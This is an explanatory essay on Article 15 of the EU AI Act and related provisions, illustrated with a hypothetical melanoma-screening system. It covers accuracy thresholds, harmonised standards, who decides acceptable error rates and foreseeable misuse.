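# What an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity means in AI safety regulation

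## What the law requires and the words it uses

Article 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article gives no figure for any of the three. High-risk systems are those subject to the Act's strictest product requirements. Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when inputs, conditions or components depart from normal, and cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks on the system.

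The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as essentially product safety legislation. AI systems are treated as products that must be made safe under one set of European rules, which are stricter for riskier systems. The Act bans a few practices outright and allows high-risk systems onto the market only if they meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

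Suppose a company sells a system that examines photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A health service uses it to screen 100,000 people, of whom 200 have the disease.

### The systems covered and the party responsible

A system is high-risk because of either the product it belongs to or the use it serves. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, gives the conditions in Article 6. The product rule covers an AI system that is a product under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The mole system falls under this rule because EU law treats diagnostic software as a medical device and normally requires an outside assessment of it. The use rule covers the uses listed in Annex III, which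 include biometric identification, recruitment and credit scoring. Unless a system with a listed use profiles people, its developer can still argue that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

The provider must ensure that the system reaches the appropriate level. The provider is the person or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The health service is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and not for private purposes. Deployers have their own duties, but Article 15 does not make them responsible for how well the system was designed. A deployer that puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider and takes on that responsibility.

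The provider also sets the system's intended purpose, which is the use it states for the system, including the context and conditions of that use. The definition covers statements in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a company cannot document a limited use while advertising a broader one. The Act also takes into account use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, which it calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

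### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page has five paragraphs, and they do not all set the same standard.

Paragraph 1 sets the general rule that systems must reach an appropriate level on all three counts and keep performing consistently "throughout their lifecycle". A mole system that reaches its level at release but drifts below it two years later therefore has a problem under paragraph 1, even if nobody has changed the software.

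Paragraph 2 applies to the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than to developers. The Commission must work with bodies that specialise in measurement to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. The paragraph does not give the Commission power to set the level, and it does not mention cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the levels of accuracy, and the measures it used, in the instructions for use.

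Paragraph 4 uses stricter language. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults or inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly where people or other systems interact with it. The provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The paragraph mentions backup and fail-safe plans as optional measures.

The same paragraph covers systems that keep learning after release. The provider must eliminate the risk of biased outputs feeding into later inputs, or reduce it "as far as possible", and must address any such feedback loop with appropriate mitigation measures. Suppose the mole system learns from the diagnoses that follow its own advice, and it clears moles on dark skin too readily. Those patients get no biopsy, their moles enter the new training data as harmless, and the next version clears such moles even more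 readily.

Paragraph 5 is about attackers, whom it describes as unauthorised third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities. Its first sentence has no qualifier at all: high-risk systems "shall be resilient" against such attempts. The next sentence asks for security solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A list of AI-specific attacks follows, against which the provider must take measures "where appropriate":

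- data poisoning, which is tampering with the data used for training
- model poisoning, which is tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, inputs designed to make the model err, such as a mole photograph with imperceptibly altered pixels
- confidentiality attacks, which aim to extract information the system should keep secret
- the exploitation of flaws in the model

Nobody can build a system that withstands every attack, so the sentence about circumstances and risks has to limit the one before it. Without that limit, every successful intrusion would prove a breach of the law.

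"Appropriate" and "as possible" are harder to reconcile. Suppose a fault in the upload software corrupts one photograph in a thousand. Under the "appropriate level" standard, the provider might argue that the harm is slight because a nurse will notice the damaged picture and take another. Under "as resilient as possible", the first question is whether the provider could have added an automatic check for damaged files. Such checks are cheap and common, so a provider without one would struggle to justify leaving it out.

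On a strict reading, paragraph 4 is a special rule that replaces the general one for errors and faults. Taken literally, that duty has no end, because an engineer can always add one more backup. A softer reading draws on the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs in its preamble, which guide interpretation but create no duties. One of them, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 64*, calls for measures that are "proportionate and effective". This reading is more workable, but it still has to give "as possible" some extra force, since the legislators put that phrase and "appropriate level" in the same article. The most likely effect is that a provider should expect to justify, under paragraph 4, leaving out each available protection. No court has decided the point, as the article does not apply yet.

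Developers should work from the article itself rather than the short summary above it on the Commission's website. The summary uses "resilient" where the law uses "as resilient as possible", and the Commission marks the summary as not legally binding.

### What "accuracy" means

In statistics and machine learning, accuracy means the share of all answers that are correct. If the mole system called every photograph harmless, it would be right about 99,800 people and wrong about 200. Its accuracy would be 99.8 per cent, but it would find no melanomas. This failure would show in its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, which would be zero. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly clears, would be 100 per cent.

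It would be odd if the 99.8 were enough for such a system to satisfy Article 15. The better reading is that accuracy means how well the system does its intended task, by whatever measures capture that. The Act doesn't define the word, so this reading is an inference from the surrounding text. Article 15(3) refers to "accuracy metrics" in the plural, which would be strange if accuracy were a single metric. Article 15(2) places accuracy and robustness beside "any other relevant performance metrics", and Article 3 defines performance as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose.

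The European Commission's *Recital 74*, the recital on Article 15, suggests a different meaning of accuracy by referring to EU law on weighing and measuring instruments, where accuracy means how close a reading is to the true value. That definition would suit a system that estimates the thickness of a tumour, but it makes little sense for one that sorts moles into suspicious and harmless. The recital cites measurement law as background to the Commission's work on benchmarks, which is a weak reason to apply that law's definition to every AI system.

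### What the level has to be appropriate to

Article 15 barely specifies what an "appropriate level" must be appropriate to. Article 8 sets out the criteria, which apply to all the requirements that follow it. Providers must meet those requirements taking into account the system's intended purpose, the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and the risk management system they run under Article 9.

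The appropriate level can depend heavily on the system's intended purpose. If the mole system only gives a second opinion to a dermatologist who examines every patient anyway, the dermatologist may still catch a melanoma that the system misses. If the system decides which patients see a dermatologist, a patient whose melanoma it misses goes home without that examination. The same sensitivity could be defensible in the first case and indefensible in the second, even if the software is identical.

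"State of the art" here means what practitioners generally accept as good practice at a given time. The words "generally acknowledged" distinguish it from the latest research result, so a record score published last month does not become the required level for all skin cancer software. The required level does rise as ordinary practice improves. Recital 74 is worded slightly more strictly than Article 8. Under the recital, systems should meet their level "in accordance with" the state of the art, while under the article, providers comply by "taking into account" the state of the art. The article prevails, so a provider can depart from common practice if it has good reasons.

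The link to risk management has the most practical effect. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures, to a level judged acceptable. It also requires tests before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. Such a threshold is an acceptance threshold, the value of a measure that the system must reach before release. The provider must therefore have a number before the test results come in, although the law does not supply one.

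### How the wording changed

Several of these features were added during the legislative process. The European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021) had a shorter Article 15 with a somewhat different balance.

| Point | Proposal of April 2021 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| General level | Appropriate "in the light of their intended purpose" | Appropriate; the reference to purpose now stands in Article 8 |
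| State of the art | Tied to risk management measures in Article 9 | Tied to all the requirements, through Article 8 |
| Errors and faults | "Resilient" | "As resilient as possible" |
| Measures against AI-specific attacks | Prevent and control | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control |
| Named threats | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | The same, plus model poisoning and confidentiality attacks |
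| Measurement | No provision | Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods |

Read literally, the proposal required unlimited resilience to errors and faults. Adding "as possible" limits that requirement to what engineering can achieve, but it is still stricter than the general rule in paragraph 1, which requires only an "appropriate level".

In January 2022, France held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments. The Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2022), dated 13 January, moved the phrase "state of the art" from Article 9 to Article 8 on the ground that it applies to everything in Articles 9 to 15. It described the state of the art as "including as reflected in relevant harmonised standards or common specifications". Article 8 as adopted omits those words, so a provider cannot assume that the published standards cover everything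 good practice requires.

According to the same note, some requirements could conflict, such as accuracy and robustness. Training the mole system to cope with blurred pictures may make it slightly worse on sharp ones. The drafters therefore wrote into Article 9 that risk management should achieve "an appropriate balance" between the requirements, and the phrase remains in the final Act. This is the clearest sign in the drafting history that the legislators did not expect a system to perform as well as possible on every requirement at once.

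### Essential requirements and technical rules

Under EU product law, a duty like the one in Article 15 is an essential requirement, which means it sets a result but leaves the technical means open. A technical rule might require a skin cancer detector to find at least 190 of 200 melanomas, on a test set of a certain size, with photographs from certain cameras. Harmonised standards, which are voluntary European technical standards written at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply that kind of detail. A company that follows one cited in the EU's Official Journal gains a presumption of conformity, so its product counts as compliant until someone shows otherwise.

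Article 15 is worded openly because it covers AI systems for uses as different as lifts, credit scoring and checking moles. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes useful general criteria as inherently difficult to derive across so many techniques and uses. A fixed figure would be wrong for most of them and would soon be out of date for the rest. But without one, a developer cannot tell from the text alone whether a sensitivity of 90 per cent complies.

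### When the duty applies

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. The legislators gave late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as their reasons. The mole system is a medical device, so the later date applies to it. Papers written before July 2026 usually give the old dates, which were 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products.

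The European Parliament did not vote on the Omnibus until 16 June 2026, according to its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), so the adoption date of 29 May in an October 2026 update of its *AI Act* (2025) timeline cannot be right. A footnote in the regulation dates the Council's decision to 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the date in its title. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

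The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 8 and 15. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the reform is more cosmetic than real and that the EU merely bought time. That is fair for the text of Article 15, but some of the changes to other articles could matter more. A new paragraph in Article 2 requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where providers of regulated products may set aside parts of Articles 9 to 15 because the law on their product already protects people at least as well. For the mole system, medical device rules might then replace some of Article 15. Under a new paragraph in Article 42, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.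 This repeats a rule already in the Cyber Resilience Act.

The law changed most for machinery. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where almost none of the AI Act applies directly. Article 15 will therefore not apply directly to a manufacturer of robots with an AI safety component. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with a consistent level of protection, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

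Older systems have a further exemption. If the company lawfully sells the first unit of its mole system before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling the same model without meeting Article 15, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Medical device law still applies. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

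## Who sets the threshold

The company that sells the mole system chooses its acceptance threshold. Other bodies can guide that choice or reject it, but the AI Act does not require any of them to provide a figure.

The choice is partly a value judgement. Suppose the company can run the same software at two settings. At the standard setting, sensitivity is 90 per cent and specificity 95 per cent, so the system finds 180 of the 200 melanomas and wrongly flags 4,990 of the 99,800 people without the disease. At the cautious setting, sensitivity is 95 per cent and specificity 90 per cent, so it finds 190 melanomas and wrongly flags 9,980 people. The cautious setting finds ten more melanomas but sends 4,990 more people without the disease to an unnecessary appointment. Tests can establish these numbers, but someone has to decide which outcome is better.

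| Who | Power over the threshold | Limit of that power |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council | Could write a figure into the Act | Left it open |
| European Commission | Requests standards, accepts or refuses them, can adopt its own specifications | Cannot rewrite a standard |
| CEN and CENELEC | Write the standards and could include figures | Cannot give a standard legal effect |
| Provider | Picks the measures and the figure | Others can find the figure too low |
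| Notified body | Can demand more tests or refuse a certificate | Reviews only some systems and sets no general level |
| Market surveillance authority | Can order correction or withdrawal | Must disprove compliance where a presumption applies |
| Courts | Decide what "appropriate" means | Act only when someone brings a case |

### The Commission's request and its veto

EU product law has left technical detail to harmonised standards since 1985, and the European Commission starts work on them with a formal request. In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, it sent a request for the Act to CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology). In June 2025 it replaced that request with C(2025)3871, which was revised to match the adopted text. The Commission's FAQ on AI standards lists ten subjects for the standards to cover, with accuracy,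 robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, drafts the standards. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers and counsellors. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write the text. The Commission is "not empowered to interfere" with the technical substance as long as the procedure follows EU law and the content meets the legal requirements. It could therefore refuse a standard that let skin cancer software miss half of all melanomas, but it could not replace that figure with its own.

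The Commission has used this power of refusal. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, for the quality management duties in Article 17, partly because that standard uses a different concept of risk. In February 2025 it also reviewed all the draft AI Act standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

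For the final review, the Commission will use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible and allow objective verification, and it should avoid interpreting the legal requirements. These criteria are hard to reconcile in an accuracy standard. A standard that tells the provider to choose a suitable threshold arguably leaves room for an arbitrary choice, but one that requires a sensitivity of 95 per cent from skin cancer software interprets the word "appropriate". The drafters will probably prescribe how a provider must choose, test and justify its threshold, but not the threshold itself. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, already leaves the acceptable level to the provider.

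Once the Official Journal cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so it rules on objections to its own decision to cite the standard. These procedures come from a 2012 regulation that the Commission has proposed to replace. Adach (2026), writing for the think tank OpenForum Europe, welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

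### The state of the standards

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures their technical boards took that October. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. If a draft does well in the public enquiry, the organisations can skip the formal vote that normally follows and leave the comments for the next version, so they could publish a standard before addressing known criticisms.

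National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and they did not approve the first one to reach the enquiry, on quality management. It failed both tests for approval, the number of members in favour and the count weighted by population. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments. After revision it became EN 18286. On 30 July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication. The Parliament's research service dates the publication to October, which is hard to reconcile with that announcement.

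The Official Journal does not yet appear to cite EN 18286. In February 2026 the Commission said that the Journal cited no standard for the AI Act. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue record from June, still lists EN 18286 as "Not Harmonized" under the Act. The July announcement calls it a harmonised standard, but a standard can be called that before it is cited, and neither the announcement nor the Parliament's October update mentions a citation. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its quality management under Article 17, so even a citation would not help the mole company show that a sensitivity of 90 per cent is enough.

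The standards that matter most for Article 15 are further behind. In February 2026 a single draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both accuracy and robustness. According to ETUC, the working group had handled the last requests for reconsideration at the end of January and was about to send the text to the Commission. By July, the number 18229-2 was being used for a draft on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists three parts in the series, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and no draft for robustness or for accuracy in general. New projects on accuracy and robustness began on 4 August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a record from the German standards institute, covers accuracy as Part 4 (prEN 18229-4), and a parallel DIN record covers robustness as Part 5 (prEN 18229-5). Cybersecurity has had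 its own draft, prEN 18282, throughout.

None of these records gives a reason for the split. Most plausibly, the committee rearranged the whole series so that each subject had its own standard. Part 1 originally combined logging, transparency and human oversight, but it went to enquiry on 28 May 2026 as a standard on logging alone, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry. Each of the five parts now corresponds to a separate item on the Commission's list. The Commission may have pushed for the change, since it criticised the structure and scope of the drafts in 2025. Separate standards can also progress at different speeds, so a subject that is ready need not wait for the others.

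After the renumbering, the DIN record for Part 2 still has the title "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes a standard on transparency. Developers who order that draft to prepare for Article 15 may receive a document on the wrong subject.

The new projects are unlikely to meet the 2026 target. EN 18286 took roughly nine months to go from the start of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, the accuracy and robustness drafts would have to enter enquiry by about February 2027 to be published before the rules for listed uses apply in December 2027, and the Commission would still have to review them. The mole company has until August 2028, so it has a better chance of having a finished standard in time.

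### What a cited standard changes

The Commission explains in its answers on standards that when a company follows a cited standard, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Each cited standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover, and the presumption applies only to those requirements.

This makes it very important whether a standard prescribes a figure or a procedure. Suppose the accuracy standard requires the company to consult dermatologists, estimate the harm from missed melanomas and record its reasons for the threshold. The company does so and chooses 90 per cent. It can then claim the presumption for a number that no public body chose, and an authority that prefers 95 per cent has to show why 90 is too low.

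A provider is allowed to prove compliance without following a standard, but doing so may be too expensive or uncertain for most companies. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that following harmonised standards can be the only practical way to demonstrate compliance.

Because of that practical force, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has treated these standards as more than private advice. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned an Irish builder who sued a supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a building. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference, so the Court can interpret it. It also held that a national court hearing such a contract claim need not accept the presumption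 as proof that the goods were fit for sale. By the same reasoning, a health service could still sue the mole company for breach of contract even if the software followed every clause of a cited standard.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free access to standards on toy safety. The Court ruled in their favour because people must be able to read the law that affects them. The mole company's patients could therefore demand to see an accuracy standard once it has been cited.

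### The Commission's unused alternatives

Article 41 lets the Commission bypass the standards bodies by adopting common specifications, which are technical rules that it writes itself and passes as implementing acts, with a committee of member states voting on them. It can do this only if two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must not cite a standard for the requirement or be expected to cite one within a reasonable period. The missed deadlines satisfy the first condition, but whether the second is met depends on how long a "reasonable period" is.

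A common specification could set a numerical threshold, such as a sensitivity of 95 per cent for melanoma screening. Providers that met it would gain a presumption of conformity for that requirement, while those that chose another solution would have to justify it as at least equivalent. A public body would then have set a figure that works almost as a legal minimum.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage", but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it might issue guidance, which could suggest suitable measures or levels but would not create a presumption of conformity.

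*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), criticises the unclear procedure for drafting common specifications and calls for safeguards to stop them from undermining the standards system. A standard must go through a public enquiry and a vote of national bodies. If the Commission drafts common specifications less openly, public authorship alone does not make them more accountable.

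The benchmarks that the Commission must encourage under Article 15(2) would affect the threshold less directly. A benchmark is a shared test, usually a fixed set of examples with an agreed way of scoring. At present, one company may report a sensitivity of 95 per cent on clear hospital photographs and another 90 per cent on blurred phone pictures, and nobody can tell which system is better. Testing both systems on the same photographs would make the figures comparable. A benchmark would not set the acceptable number of missed melanomas, but buyers and assessors would soon see what good systems achieve. A provider far below that level would struggle to argue that it had taken the state of the art into account.

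It is unclear whether Article 15(2) has led to any benchmarks. The Commission mentioned none in its public answers on AI standards or its reply to the Ombudsman, but this is weak evidence because neither was an inventory of such work. The nearest equivalents under way are measurement standards. JTC 21 is drafting prEN 18281 on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, which would include the mole system, and is working with international bodies on a counterpart for systems that process language. ETUC describes the language draft as covering quantitative metrics and how to apply them. Two providers can use standards like these to measure accuracy in the same way, but the standards provide methods, not shared sets of test cases.

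### The provider's decision and the outside check

With no cited standard, common specification or official figure, the provider must choose and defend a threshold. The type of system determines whether anyone outside the company must approve that choice before sale.

Most systems on the Annex III list need no outside approval. Under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring or recruitment system checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The provider can therefore decide for itself that its threshold is appropriate and start selling the system. It is still legally responsible for the declaration and must keep the documentation for the authorities.

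Providers of biometric systems on the list can assess themselves only if they have fully applied cited standards or common specifications for the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products before sale. Because the standards are delayed, more biometric systems must go to outside assessors, while credit scoring systems remain under self-assessment whether or not standards exist.

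Because the mole system is a medical device, a notified body assesses it, and the assessment includes the AI Act's requirements. The assessors can examine the test data, demand further evidence and run their own tests if the company's do not satisfy them. They might ask why the company tested mainly on light skin, or why it settled for 90 per cent when comparable products reach 95. If the answers are poor, they can refuse the certificate, without which the company cannot sell the system.

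Even so, a notified body judges one product at a time. Its refusal does not bind other notified bodies, so one might accept a threshold that another would reject. Many notified bodies are private companies, and manufacturers choose and pay the one that assesses their product. These bodies therefore have an interest in keeping customers as well as in protecting their reputation and official approval.

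Market surveillance authorities can challenge the threshold after a system is sold, even if it has a certificate, and courts make the final decision on what the law required. Until courts have decided some cases, a provider has to estimate what they would accept.

### Who ought to decide

The best argument for letting people close to the product set the figure is that a committee writing one standard for every use cannot know how much harm an error does in each setting. The mole company can study the clinic, the patients and the dermatologists who act on the results. It can also revise its figure as treatment improves, while a committee may take years to revise a standard.

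The Commission similarly told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the results. It refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude experts from companies that develop AI systems. A committee without such experts might well write tests that nobody can carry out.

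The company knows better than anyone how many melanomas each setting misses, but it has no special insight into whether finding ten more cancers is worth 4,990 needless appointments. It also has a financial interest in the answer, because it has to pay for more development if its software falls short of a higher threshold, while patients bear the harm from cancers missed under a lower threshold.

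Critics see the same problem one step earlier, in the committee itself. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, argues that the technology industry dominates the bodies writing the AI standards and so writes the rules for its own products. The group's researcher Bram Vranken told Euronews (2025) that standard setting was being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. Experts who set the share of qualified applicants that a recruitment system may wrongly reject are deciding how society should treat people, unlike experts who agree on how to measure the strength of a cable.

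Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, explain why reassigning the decision within this system does not solve the problem. If standards bodies answer such questions themselves, they lack democratic legitimacy, because their technical debates tend to exclude the public. If they only write down what people already agree on, they leave the hard questions to developers and users, and the standard gives a false sense of safety. A standard that prescribes a procedure but no figure would be an example of the second case.

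It is hard to establish how far industry dominates JTC 21. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of its experts. That claim is based on a spring 2025 survey that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered, and ETUC's newsletter warns that the sample may not be representative. The figure also depends on who counts as independent, since a consultant may work for industry clients. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

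The number of experts taking part is also a poor measure of influence. Groups for small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers all have representatives following the work, and Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. These groups receive EU funding, averaging €366,000 a year for the trade union confederation ETUC's standards work in all fields and €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC. They still find the length and cost of the process a serious obstacle. It is less of an obstacle for a large company, which can pay staff to attend for years.

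Corporate Europe Observatory took its case to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It asked the Commission to make experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents public, and to ensure that consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling covers standards only after citation. It argued that drafts are not yet part of EU law because they have no legal effect, and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants.

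The Commission's distinction is legally tidy, but it means the public gains the right to read an accuracy standard only after experts have decided what it should require. People can comment on the proposed text during the public enquiry, but they don't learn which experts argued for a weaker version or who employed them.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the case summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it subjects their work to meaningful review before approval. She still urged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency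 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public two days later. The Commission is free to reject the suggestions, and accepting them all would make it clearer to the public who shapes the standards without changing who writes them.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a different remedy, "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legal authority to make the ethical decision have the information they need. The mole company would publish its results at both settings, and the health service, which answers to the public for both missed cancers and waiting lists, would choose the setting. The provider would still have to ensure that every setting it offered met Article 15.

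This division of labour suits the mole system because the health service has reasons to care about both kinds of error, but it suits credit scoring less well. A bank that receives full test results may prefer the setting that rejects more of the borrowers who would repay, since a default costs it more than a lost customer. Rejected applicants have no say in that choice, so for systems like this, disclosure to the deployer would have to come with a minimum level that a public body sets or at least reviews.

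## Which uses and failures a developer must foresee

No provider can test a product against everything that might happen to it, so the AI Act limits the provider's duty mainly by foreseeability. A provider must deal with uses and failures that it knows about or could reasonably have predicted. This limit comes from Article 9, on risk management, which providers must take into account when complying with Article 15. Article 15(4), as the European Commission reproduces it, requires resilience against errors and faults that "may occur", whether or not they were foreseeable.

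### From the intended purpose to a list of risks

A provider starts by stating the intended purpose. The mole company might write that its system sorts photographs of adults' moles into suspicious and harmless, that a trained nurse takes each photograph with a specified clinical camera, and that a doctor reviews every result before the patient hears it. Under Article 3(12), all of this is part of the intended purpose. If the sales brochure says the system works with any phone, the intended purpose also covers phone photographs, and the company has to reach its level of accuracy on them too.

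The provider then lists predictable misuse. This can come from people's predictable behaviour or from interaction with other systems, and Article 3(13), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, expressly includes other AI systems. The definition doesn't require wrongdoing, so a nurse who uses her own phone because the camera battery is flat is misusing the system in this sense.

The draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), repeats this definition and adds two notes. One extends foreseeable behaviour to all types of relevant users, and the other includes both intentional and unintentional misuse. Under the second note, the company has to consider a clinic manager who deliberately breaks the rules by dropping the doctor's review to shorten a waiting list. The notes could still change, since the draft only went out for public enquiry in May 2026.

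The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse explicitly includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. For example, the hospital's picture archive might use an AI tool that smooths and compresses photographs before the system that assesses moles receives them. The tool may remove the fine pigment patterns that distinguish a melanoma, even though nobody in the clinic has done anything unusual.

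The European Commission's Recital 65 limits the misuse a provider must foresee to what results from "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of the particular system's characteristics and use. A provider should therefore look for misuse that the system's design encourages. For example, medical software that answers within two seconds and shows a large green tick makes it tempting to skip the doctor.

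With both lists in hand, the provider turns to risks. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out four steps in paragraph 2:

- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
- estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse
- evaluate other risks that show up in data collected after release
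- adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step

The provider must act on the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as evaluate them. Paragraph 5 requires it to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, all the risks identified and evaluated under paragraph 2, and under Recital 65, mitigation measures should cover foreseeable misuse too. A provider might argue otherwise because the last step refers back only to risks in intended use, but that narrow cross-reference looks like a drafting mistake.

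### Phones, skin tones and missing doctors

Suppose nurses misuse the system by using phones to photograph 10,000 of the 100,000 people screened, and 20 of the 200 melanomas are in that group. If sensitivity falls from 90 per cent to 70 per cent on phone pictures, the system misses six of those melanomas instead of two. Recital 65 says that dealing with foreseeable misuse should not require the provider to train the system further, although it encourages providers to consider doing so. The company must still address the problem it predicted, but it could do so without changing the model, by having the software reject pictures from unapproved cameras.

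Skin tones missing from the training data raise a different legal problem. If nearly all the training photographs show light skin, the system may miss more melanomas on dark skin. That is a failure in intended use, because the system is supposed to screen adults with dark skin too. The recital's relief from extra training therefore does not apply. The company also cannot claim the failure was unforeseeable, since researchers have written for years about the shortage of dark skin in dermatology image collections.

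Even if the company restricted the intended purpose to patients with light skin, use on other patients would be foreseeable misuse, because a health service that screens a whole population will predictably photograph everyone. The restriction would also give some ethnic groups a worse service, which is a risk to fundamental rights that Article 9 covers alongside risks to health.

Using the system without a doctor can cause harm even when the software has no technical fault. At the standard setting, the system misses 20 of the 200 melanomas. If the reviewing doctors catch half of those, ten patients go home with an undetected cancer, but if a clinic drops the review, 20 do. Article 9(5) requires the provider to consider the training it can expect of the deployer and the context in which people will presumably use the system. In a health service short of dermatologists, that context includes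 pressure to skip the review. The company could withhold each result until a doctor has signed in.

### What the provider may leave out

Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by providing adequate technical information. Suppose patients with a suspicious mole wait eight months for an appointment, and some cancers spread in the meantime. The provider can't hire dermatologists for the health service, so most of that risk falls outside Article 9.

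Some of the provider's responsibility remains, because giving information also counts as a way of reducing risk. At the standard setting, the system flags 5,170 people, of whom 180 have melanoma. If the company tells the health service to expect 5,170 flagged people, the service can plan appointments before screening starts. Information from the provider would make a difference to all but a few risks.

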